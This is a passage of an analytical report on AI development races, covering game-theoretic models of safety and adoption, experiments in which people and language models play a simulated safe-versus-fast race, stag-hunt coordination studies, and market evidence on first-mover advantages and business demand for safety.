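*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer for several rounds, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt without checking and some never adopt. Vigilant users check the product, which lowers their payoff, and stop using it if it is unsafe. Some vigilant users check less often after three safe rounds in a row, and others check less often after three unsafe ones. Developers get a lower payoff when they take care to make the product safe, but unsafe developers face a penalty from an institution such as a regulator.

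The stable outcomes depend on the size of the penalty and on whether an unsafe product is still useful to its buyer.

| | Penalty below the cost of care | Penalty above the cost of care |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe AI is still useful to the user | Unsafe and widely adopted | Safe and widely adopted |
| Unsafe AI harms the user | Unsafe and not adopted | Either safe and widely adopted, or unsafe and not adopted |

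Two stable outcomes exist only in the bottom right cell. Suppose care costs a developer 0.5, the penalty is 1, a safe product is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. If no users are vigilant, a developer does better by being careful when more than half of users adopt, and a user does better by adopting when more than one sixth of developers are careful. If both shares start above these thresholds, the populations move towards safe, widely adopted AI, but if both start below them, adoption collapses.

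Vigilant users cannot permanently replace the penalty. Each user would prefer that someone else do the checking. Once all developers are careful, checking costs money and finds nothing, so users who don't check do better and others copy them.

However, only a few users need to be vigilant. With a penalty of 0.1, a developer's revenue of 4 per round and ten rounds of play, a developer benefits from being careful if about 11 per cent of adopting users are vigilant, because an unsafe developer loses those users after the first round. Whether that many users remain vigilant depends on the cost of checking. Bashir and colleagues ran simulations with these values, starting from equal shares of every strategy. When the cost was low, nearly all developers became careful. At a cost of 0.5 per round, care and vigilance rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers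 exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

Developers stayed careful at higher checking costs when simulated users learned by trial and error instead of copying others. When users tried a random strategy in 10 per cent of rounds, 56 per cent of developers were still careful at a checking cost of 2. Experimentation kept a few vigilant users in the population even when vigilance was no longer worthwhile. Published audits and standard documentation would also help, by lowering the cost of checking.

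In this model, as in Alalawi and colleagues' model, a user who rejects an unsafe product goes without AI instead of buying from a safer rival. Both models therefore show when customers can push the industry toward safety, but not whether one developer can win customers from another by being safer.

### First-mover advantage and safety demand together

The two-developer game at the start of this report includes both forces, but its buyers always notice which developer is careful. If they notice only with probability q, the expected shift of business towards the careful developer is qd instead of d, and x becomes f − qd. The table shows the effect when safety demand d is 3.5.

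| First-mover advantage f | Racing only | Both equilibria | Careful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | q below 29% | q from 29% to 86% | q above 86% |
| 3 | q below 57% | q above 57% | Never |

Buyers thus need to know more when the first-mover advantage is larger. At f = 3, even perfectly informed buyers don't eliminate the racing equilibrium.

A limited search found no published model that combines competing providers, a first-mover advantage and buyers who choose and pay according to safety. Gan's brief review of race models, from November 2026, describes none with such buyers. The game of Han and colleagues comes closest, with rivals, a prize for finishing first and customers who abandon products they know to be unsafe. But those customers pay no premium for safety, and they discover unsafe products at a fixed rate, regardless of what they expect from developers. Choi and colleagues model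 the first-mover advantage in more detail, but in their model firms wait because of liability. How buyers' expectations would change during a race between developers is therefore still an open question.

### Harms that customers will not pay to prevent

A customer will pay to avoid its own losses, including any that its own customers or the courts impose on it, but not to prevent externalities. Askell and colleagues give the example of biased software that predicts reoffending, which harms the people accused of crimes and not the courts that buy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of intimate images made without consent, which harm the people depicted. It adds that developers have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Askell and colleagues also give the example of a loss of trust in online information, which is diffuse,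 delayed and hard to trace.

Some customers prefer products without safeguards because they intend to do harm, such as using facial recognition to suppress political speech. These customers want a product less as it becomes safer, so their demand rewards less careful developers. Askell and colleagues note that Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition, since a company that isn't liable for misuse may spend more on safeguards than it gains from them.

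A catastrophe would harm customers too, but each has little reason to pay more for a safer product. Suppose that 1,000 businesses would each lose $10 million in a catastrophe, and that its probability would fall by one percentage point if they all switched to a more careful developer. The switch would be worth $100,000 to each business, so if the safer product cost $50,000 more, they would all be better off switching together. But a business that switched alone would reduce the probability by only a thousandth as much, which is worth $100 to it, so each would keep the cheaper product.

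## Experiments with people and language models playing AI races

Formal models predict what developers will do if they compare the payoffs and expect their rivals to do the same. When there are two equilibria, the models often don't determine which one will result. Experiments can help show whether players behave as predicted and which equilibrium they reach, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and watches what the players choose. Two recent experiments use the same simulated AI race, one with people and one with language models. Many more experiments have tested how people play stag hunts.

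### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran through the online platform Prolific. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. Each pair played two companies racing for "technological supremacy".

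In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to develop safely or unsafely. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

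Players also earned points in every round. If both played safe, each earned 1, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. At the end, only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum risk multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe.

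Three groups of participants faced maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. After the first round, they made unsafe moves 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time, respectively. Before collecting the data, Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they did not. The higher rate at 10 per cent is hard to interpret because the three groups played at different times and differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

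The payoffs gave participants a strong reason to behave differently at 60 and 90 per cent. Suppose that each player decides at the start to be always safe or always unsafe, and let r be the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, the player on the left expects:

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − r) | 68(1 − r) |

Both outcomes are equilibria when r is between 0.515 and 0.921, and the tipping point falls steeply as r rises within that range. At r = 0.6, a player should choose safety if it thinks its rival is more than 68 per cent likely to do so, but at r = 0.9 a 3 per cent likelihood is enough.

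Participants could also change course during the race, so a player who is always safe is easy to exploit. A rival can win the whole prize with a single unsafe move. In a nine-round race with r = 0.9, that move carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback and raises the rival's expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the other player's previous move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these included, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they tested. Both players race in every equilibrium at 10 and 60 per cent, while at 90 per cent the only equilibrium has both starting safe and copying each other, so neither is ever unsafe.

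So the larger game also predicts much safer play at 90 per cent than at 60. Domingos and Han could fit their data only by assuming that players learn very imperfectly. In the version that fits best, a player who compares its strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches only 62 per cent of the time.

The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after the rival made a safe one. The points earned in each round do not explain this, because an unsafe move always earns 1.4 points more than a safe one. Participants may have been retaliating or protecting their chance of the prize.

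The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe move were about a third higher for each step it was behind. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reverses, and players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against interpreting them as causal.

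### What a larger prize would change

Domingos and Han used only one prize, but their payoffs also show how the equilibria would change with others. For a prize B, always being safe is an equilibrium when r is at least

1 − (B/2 + 9)/(B + 21.6),

and always being unsafe is an equilibrium when r is at most

1 − 5.4/(B/2 + 18).

The table gives the results for three prizes. They are calculations for players who never change course, not experimental findings.

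| Prize | Racing is the only equilibrium | Both are equilibria | Safety is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | r below 0.543 | 0.543 to 0.807 | r above 0.807 |
| 100 | r below 0.515 | 0.515 to 0.921 | r above 0.921 |
| 200 | r below 0.508 | 0.508 to 0.954 | r above 0.954 |

A larger prize B keeps racing stable at higher levels of risk, but hardly changes the point at which safety becomes an equilibrium. Against a safe rival, a safe player gets half the prize, while an unsafe player has a chance of 1 − r of avoiding a setback and getting all of it. When the prize is large, this comparison largely determines the player's choice, so safety becomes an equilibrium at a risk close to 0.5. A player who is safe against an unsafe rival gives up any share of the prize, and this sacrifice grows with B.

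In the two-developer game, by contrast, a larger first-mover advantage could eliminate the careful equilibrium. The results differ because an accident in Domingos and Han's race destroys the prize. If an accident wiped out only the winner's earnings from the rounds, being unsafe would be better at all three prizes, whatever the rival did. How a first-mover advantage affects the number of equilibria therefore depends on whether an accident would destroy that advantage.

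### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the experiment with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them small versions. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 56 per cent for people.

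The next table shows how people and five of the models responded to the maximum risk.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after the first round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

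The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, and the two OpenAI models showed no steady trend. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply. Nearly all its moves were unsafe when the risk was 10 per cent and almost none were at 90 per cent, and its overall rate suggests that it was nearly always safe at 60 per cent too. At each level, this behaviour is close to whichever fixed strategy, always safe or always unsafe, gives a pair of players the higher expected payoff. At 10 per cent, the expected payoff is 61.2 each for two unsafe players and 59 each for two safe ones, but at 60 per cent two unsafe players can expect only 27.2 each.

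Two copies of one model can reach the better outcome more easily than two unrelated players, because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. Claude Opus 5's results therefore don't show that it would play safely against a different model.

People varied much more than any model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human participants, whereas three patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it behaved differently from them. A rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people did next, but a poor predictor of what the model did.

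Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious of six levels to the most risk-seeking also raised the models' unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitudes to risk, which Domingos and Han measured with a choice of gambles before the race, were almost unrelated to how people played.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed comprehension test for a different, weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent.

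Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five companies. With more companies, each safe company's share of the prize is smaller, but a single unsafe company can still win all of it. Under the payoffs they used, and if companies never change course, safety is an equilibrium only when the maximum risk is above about 0.69 with three companies, 0.78 with four and 0.83 with five. Racing is an equilibrium at every level of risk below 1.

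Neither of the two models tested in these races became steadily less safe as companies were added. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16 per cent of moves with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Each rate comes from only 30 races, ten at each level of risk. Adding companies also changed the round payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of companies.

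GPT-5-nano's results gave some support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With no description of the executive, it made unsafe moves 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. With risk-seeking descriptions, it made unsafe moves more often when leading than when last, perhaps because such moves had put the riskier players in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to how often it made unsafe moves.

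In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play users as well as developers and regulators, using the payoffs of Alalawi and colleagues. In some games, users could make adoption depend on the regulator's reputation. In single-round games, this option led to more adoption and safer development with GPT-4o, but to unsafe products and no adoption with Mistral Large. As in Alalawi and colleagues' model, users could not switch to a safer developer.

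### Which equilibrium people reach in a stag hunt

Stag-hunt experiments offer much more evidence on how people choose between two equilibria. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data on 970 participants in eight earlier experiments and reports a new one. In the main version of the new experiment, 70 students played 16 different stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round.

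Two players who both chose stag earned 90 points each, and two who both chose hare earned 60 each. The games differed in how many points each player earned when one chose stag, which corresponds to being careful, and the other chose hare, which corresponds to being fast. The table shows six of the games.

| Hare against stag | Stag against hare | Tipping point | Chose stag in round 1 | In round 15 |
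|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Across all 16 games, players chose stag 61 per cent of the time in the first round and 51 per cent in the last. They chose it more often when the tipping point was low, and experience strengthened this effect. The tipping point does not explain everything, since half the players still chose stag in the fifth game, where it was 80 per cent. This may be because a failed attempt lost them only 20 points.

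The same payoffs could also lead to opposite outcomes. In the game with a tipping point of 43 per cent, more than 90 per cent of players in one session came to choose stag, but fewer than 20 per cent did in another. This is expected if both outcomes are stable and early choices determine which one a group reaches. Stag is risk-dominant whenever the tipping point is below one half, so the result also shows that risk dominance does not guarantee the better outcome.

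Players can also learn to choose stag when it is not risk dominant. When other participants played only the game with a tipping point of 62 per cent, instead of all 16 games at once, the share choosing stag rose to a high level over time. In the earlier experiments with a tipping point of 80 per cent, players tended to choose stag more often if they expected to meet the same partner more often. AI developers meet the same few rivals repeatedly, which may help them cooperate, but they also compete in several markets at once.

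Some people are consistently more willing to risk cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found in *Coordination and Cooperation* that people who choose stag in a single stag hunt are more likely to cooperate in games that repeat indefinitely. When there are only a few developers, the outcome may therefore depend partly on who runs them.

Larger groups do much worse. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) reviews experiments with a stag hunt in which the least careful player determines the result for everyone. In Weber's version, each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7, and their payoff depends on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Each player earns 90 cents if all choose 7 and 30 cents if all choose 1, but a player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

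By the fifth round, 86 per cent of pairs had reached the best outcome, but only 18 per cent of groups of three had. None of the 24 groups of six or more reached it, and in most of these at least one player had fallen to the lowest level. Size matters because players in larger groups need more confidence in each of the others. If the others choose only 1 or 7, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 when the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. With one other player, that player needs to be 50 per cent likely to choose 7, but with five others acting independently, each needs to be 87 per cent likely.

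Communication helps small groups, according to Weber, but large groups often fail even when members can talk. Weber found that a group could do better by starting with two people and gradually growing to twelve. When newcomers could see the results of earlier rounds, several groups kept their lowest effort above 1, and some kept it at 7. The lowest effort fell to 1 in every group whose newcomers could not see those results, and in every group that began with twelve people.

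This suggests that two or three developers could establish careful practice first and let others join, if the newcomers can see that the first developers have kept to it. How well the comparison fits depends on what makes care worthwhile. If the danger is a shared catastrophe, one careless developer may undo the benefit of the others' restraint, as in Weber's game. If the reward comes from customers who can recognise a safe product, a careful developer can keep its reward when a rival is careless, so more rivals need not make care so much harder to sustain.

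### Small stakes and missing customers

The prize in Domingos and Han's race was £2, and a participant who had a setback lost at most a bonus. The students in the main version of Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment could earn at most $41.50. These results can't show how a company would act if an accident could bankrupt it or if coming second could cost it billions. It is also unclear whether larger stakes would make people more or less cautious, since they raise both the reward for winning and the loss from an accident.

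Developers also decide differently from the people and models in these experiments. Participants in the AI race had two minutes for each move, while a company can spend months on a release decision that involves engineers, lawyers and investors. Companies can also make public commitments or allow outside inspections. Because a setback in the race harmed only the player who took the risk, the experiment gives no evidence on how much developers would give up to protect the public.

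None of these experiments varied customers' willingness to pay for safety. In Domingos and Han's race, sales go to the faster developer. The payoffs in each round match those in Han and colleagues' earlier model when customers have no chance of finding out which developer is unsafe. An experimenter could therefore test the effect of customers by raising that chance and leaving the prize at 100. The table shows the predicted effect for players who never change course.

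| Chance per round that customers find out | Both outcomes are equilibria | Tipping point at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | r from 0.515 to 0.921 | 68% |
| 50% | r from 0.468 to 0.745 | 39% |
| 100% | r from 0.410 to 0.460 | None, as safety is the only equilibrium |

Informed customers mainly lower the level of risk above which racing stops being an equilibrium, whereas a larger prize raises it. With a 50 per cent chance of customers finding out, doubling the prize to 200 would raise that level from 0.745 back to 0.857. People didn't respond when the risk increased from 60 to 90 per cent, but an experiment that varied both the prize and the chance of customers finding out could test whether they respond to those changes. If some participants played the buyers, it could also test whether low expectations of the whole industry keep buyers from paying for safety.

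## Market evidence on how large and lasting first-mover advantages are

Players in an experiment know what finishing first is worth, but AI developers have to estimate how many customers an early release will win and how long those customers will stay. They can base these estimates on the history of other industries and of early leads in AI.

### Earlier market pioneers

In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) describe three ways for a pioneer to keep its lead. It can stay ahead in technology, take control of scarce assets, or benefit from customers' reluctance to switch. Followers also have advantages, because they can copy what the pioneer paid to develop, wait until it is clear what customers want, and exploit a new technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt.

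*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. It found that 47 per cent of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was 10 per cent. Earlier studies had put the average near 30 per cent, but they relied largely on databases of surviving companies, which often reported their own pioneer status. Such data leave out failed pioneers and may count a successful latecomer as a pioneer. For example, if five of ten pioneers fail and the others each hold 20 per cent of their markets, the average share is 20 per cent among the survivors but 10 per cent among all ten.

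The companies that led these markets in their early growth entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. AI developers often release competing models within weeks of each other, so these studies are better evidence of whether a pioneer's lead lasts than of how much a developer loses from a short delay.

New types of product have already changed who leads in AI. Okta, which sells software for managing employees' logins, divides business AI since 2022 into three periods. GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, had an early lead in the first period, but the second began only five months later, when ChatGPT launched.

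### Data from users

A developer with more users collects more prompts and corrections, which it can use to improve its model and attract still more users. Choi and colleagues cite a report in which the Portuguese competition authority found that such data are especially useful for unusual requests that developers can't easily anticipate.

In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) argue that this feedback protects a leader only if additional data keeps improving the product, stays relevant, and is hard for rivals to obtain or replace. A smart thermostat, for example, learns a household's habits within days, so its maker gains little from having more data than a rival.

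OpenAI's experience suggests that data feedback has not been decisive in AI. The company had half the business market at the end of 2023, and presumably more usage data than its rivals, but it lost that lead within two years. Its data may still have slowed the loss of market share.

### Switching costs

Customers may stay with a provider because switching is difficult. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that users can't easily take their conversation history and personalisation with them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that software that lets a model operate other tools may need rewriting, because providers use different formats. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol reduce this work, but stored memories remain hard to export.

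Businesses also learn how to test and adapt a particular model, and some of this knowledge is useless with another provider's model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) calls this "learning-based lock-in". Published configurations and adaptation tools weaken this lock-in by letting a business reuse more of its earlier work when it switches providers.

Evidence from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection, is mixed. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 per cent of its tokens. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, even though open models performed about 90 per cent as well. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* attributes the higher price partly to switching costs. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so customers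 may instead be paying for qualities that benchmarks don't measure.

*State of AI* (2026), which the venture capital firm a16z co-wrote with OpenRouter, finds that about 40 per cent of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than among users who started later. Its explanation is that these models were the first to solve certain problems, and that the users then built their systems around them. But people who adopt a new model immediately may be heavier users, which would raise their retention even without lock-in.

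Even the best of these groups lost more than half its users in five months. Ordinary software companies keep roughly 90 per cent of their customers over that period, according to the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz. The comparison exaggerates the turnover between developers, because a customer who switches from an old Claude model to a new one is counted as lost but still pays Anthropic.

### Computing power and reputation

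Computing power, which developers need to train models and serve customers, is a scarce asset in Lieberman and Montgomery's sense. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) find large economies of scale and scope, which may concentrate the market in future even though competition is now fierce. Data from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, are consistent with this. The number of developers offering closed models on OpenRouter stayed at 10 from April to December 2025, although many new developers of open models arrived.

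Scale may therefore limit how many developers can compete at the frontier, but it doesn't ensure that the first one stays ahead. In spring 2026, Anthropic's customers faced outages and usage limits. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp expected a deal with SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, to relieve the shortage of computing power. A developer that can buy computing power from a competitor doesn't need to have secured it before its rivals.

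A good reputation can also keep customers. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more on OpenRouter than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it cost more ($3 per million input tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60 per cent against 73). Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, suggests that brand loyalty, better integration with coding tools or unmeasured quality might explain this. The Gemini version was also new, and Google at first restricted how much customers could use it. Fradkin also found that customers took up Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly even though Google's earlier models had not led the benchmarks, so a weaker reputation did not keep it out of the market.

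### What happened to OpenAI's early lead

Investors' surveys show that OpenAI has lost ground, but they differ on who leads. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50 per cent at the end of 2023 to 25 per cent by mid-2025. Anthropic's share rose from 12 per cent (Menlo's 2024 report, quoted in Willison 2024) to 32 per cent, and Google had 20 per cent by mid-2025. a16z, an investor in OpenAI, reports in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* that OpenAI leads with about 56 per cent of spending. In that survey, 78 per cent of chief information officers at large companies were using OpenAI's models in production and 44 per cent were using Anthropic's.

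Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and pays invoices, publishes the share of its business customers that pay each AI provider. These figures come from payment records, so they don't depend on what respondents remember. The table combines Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, its *Anthropic's breakout month*, its April report, and an update by its lead economist, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

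| Month | Pay OpenAI | Pay Anthropic | Pay for any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | 44.8% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% | 46.8% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | 50.6% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | 56.8% |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI within a year, but more businesses were paying OpenAI at the end of that year than at the start. Google's share was 4.5 per cent in January, though payment records may not include AI bundled with other software. The share of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3 per cent.

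In January, 16 per cent of businesses paid both leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 per cent a year earlier, and 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. The January figures imply that about 41 per cent of businesses paying either company paid both, and that share had risen to 52 per cent by summer, according to Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026). Ramp had thought that businesses might be trying both before choosing one, in which case the overlap would have shrunk.

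About 4 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business customers cancelled each month. At that rate, each company would lose 39 per cent within a year, though some of those customers might stop using AI rather than move to a rival. A business that pays both providers can also shift work between them without cancelling. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in November 2026 spending on OpenAI fell by 6.2 per cent while spending on Anthropic rose by 5.5 per cent.

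Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model on Microsoft's Azure cloud service rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave one model more than 90 per cent of their work. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's at the time, so the figures are weak evidence about how loyal firms are to a developer.

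Ramp's shares also give a small subscription the same weight as a very large contract. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that the index counts any payment made during the month by the more than 85,000 US businesses it covers. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. If those few businesses are much more or less loyal than the rest, the cancellation rate is a poor measure of how secure a developer's revenue is.

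The lead changed even faster on OpenRouter. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent in early 2025, Google's passed 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and xAI's rose sharply in late August. The ten most-used models that December had about 60 per cent of all use, and none of them had existed in February. But new models didn't always take customers from rivals. New versions of Claude Sonnet mainly replaced older ones, and some successful models from Google and xAI caused no immediate fall in the use of others. A developer can therefore gain customers without a rival losing any, which can't happen in the two-developer game.

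### Open-weight models and falling prices

Open-weight models could erode a leader's advantage by offering customers a cheaper substitute. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87 per cent less than closed models of similar measured intelligence. The open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December.

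Few businesses on Ramp buy open models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that 6.4 per cent of businesses paying for AI used platforms that offer open models. These platforms also sell closed models, so the share of businesses buying open ones is probably lower. By November 2026, open models accounted for about 1 per cent of business AI spending, excluding models that businesses ran themselves.

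Kharazian thinks their main effect is to limit what the leaders can charge. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by early September, and Kharazian reports a further fall of 21 per cent in one month that autumn. A leader may thus keep its market share but earn less from it, which would reduce its first-mover advantage.

### A lead in automated AI research

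A developer can also use its best model to build the next one. Choi and colleagues, citing Korinek and Vipra, warn that this "intelligence feedback loop" could put the leader so far ahead that it dominates the market.

Suppose one developer is three months ahead, and each developer's research speed depends only on how capable its own AI is. The follower then reaches every milestone three months after the leader, however fast both become, but the gap between their products grows as research speeds up. If AI makes research ten times faster, the follower's product is behind by as much progress as used to take 30 months.

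The lead in time could also grow if the leader spent its extra revenue on computing power or kept its best model for its own research. It could shrink if the follower bought access to the leader's model or copied its methods.

Leads in capability were getting shorter up to the end of 2025. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each remained the most capable model for about a year, according to Demirer and colleagues, but from April 2024 the lead changed hands more often and by smaller margins. Tunguz puts the average time at the top at 41 days. Followers evidently offset whatever advantage the leader gained from using its own AI, but that advantage was smaller when AI did less of the research. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that AI progress will accelerate dramatically before 2030 if AI begins to speed up AI research.

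As in the short races that Han and colleagues model, customers would have little influence over this kind of lead, unless the developer needed their money to continue.

### Why beliefs matter even if they are wrong

Developers act on the first-mover advantage they expect, which may differ from the one they would get. Suppose the first-mover advantage f and safety demand d are both 2 in the two-developer game, so racing and care are both equilibria. If the developers believe f is 3.5, each thinks it should be fast whatever its rival does, so both race.

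The developers won't discover their mistake by racing, because when both are fast neither is first, and each gets 3 whatever the value of f. A developer could test its belief by being careful while its rival was fast. It would get 2 if the advantage was 2, and 0.5 if it was 3.5. Both are less than the 3 it gets by racing, so it has no reason to try this unless it values what it would learn.

A developer that correctly believes f is 2 should still be fast if it thinks its rival believes f is 3.5. Evidence that early leads fade would therefore restore the careful equilibrium only if each developer knew that the other accepted the evidence.

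Gan's figure for the value of a one-year head start also reflects what the labs believe it is worth. Gan inferred the figure from an assumption about how hard the labs race, so it would be the same even if the labs were wrong about the head start's value.

Some people in the industry expected OpenAI's early lead to last longer. BigDATAwire quotes Tim Tully, a partner at Menlo Ventures, who said in 2025 that some might be surprised to see Anthropic overtake OpenAI "given its first mover advantage". The change in market shares since then may have lowered expectations of first-mover advantages in today's products, but developers could still race because they expect a lead in automated research to be worth more.

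### Which equilibria the evidence suggests

In the two-developer game, racing is the only equilibrium if speed brings a net gain of more than 10 per cent of the market. Market shares on OpenRouter have moved by more than this after new releases, but usually not for long. Suppose that an early release wins an extra 25 per cent of the market for 41 days. The gain averages about 3 per cent over a year. Five such releases a year would raise the average to 14 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent threshold if buyers don't reward safety. A short-lived advantage may therefore sustain a race if a developer can win it repeatedly. This is only a rough guide, because the threshold depends on the game's invented costs.

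OpenAI's early lead did not last. In Menlo's figures, its share of the two leaders' combined business use fell from 81 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2025. In the example from Choi and colleagues, racing is the only equilibrium if the early firm keeps a share k above 78 per cent. The evidence from product markets therefore fits the middle range, where racing and care can both be equilibria, better than the range where only racing is. For care to be an equilibrium, it would still have to be worthwhile when rivals are careful too, which depends partly on demand for safety.

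This conclusion is tentative because none of these studies measures what a developer loses by testing a finished model for another month. Anthropic's rise shows that a later entrant can catch up, but not that a delay does little harm. If a model stays at the top for only 41 days, a month's delay could use up most of that time. And if automated research turns a three-month lead into years of extra progress, racing could be the only equilibrium, no matter how quickly leads in today's products disappear.

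## Market evidence on whether business customers pay for safety

If early leads in today's products are short-lived, modest demand for safety might be enough to make careful development an equilibrium. Business customers often say they want safe AI, but they mean several different things by it. Some of these things are much easier for a buyer to observe than others, and some mainly benefit people other than the buyer.

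| What a buyer may mean by safety | Can the buyer observe it? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Mostly, by trying the model on its own work | The buyer |
| Data protection | Partly, since a contract states the rules but can't show that the developer follows them | The buyer and the people its data describe |
| Security against attack | Partly, through testing | The buyer and its customers |
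| Legal cover | Yes, in the contract | The buyer |
| Agents that stay within instructions | Only by checking what they did | The buyer, and outsiders an agent might harm |
| Prevention of catastrophe | Hardly at all | Everyone |

Legal cover, such as a developer's promise to pay a customer's legal costs, moves a loss from one company to another without preventing it. In Tsoy's model, moving liability this way doesn't change how much safety training anyone does.

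Some of these aims also conflict. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reports that when Anthropic released Fable, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, even data from businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said it needed the data to stop people from bypassing the safeguards. A measure meant to protect the public thus gave business customers less data protection.

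Stratechery treats the change as a test of whether customers would leave. Anthropic's share of the businesses in Ramp's payment data was about 10 percentage points higher in October 2026 than in April, before the change, so there was no mass departure. These figures can't show how many businesses avoided Fable and used other Claude models instead.

### What buyers say they want

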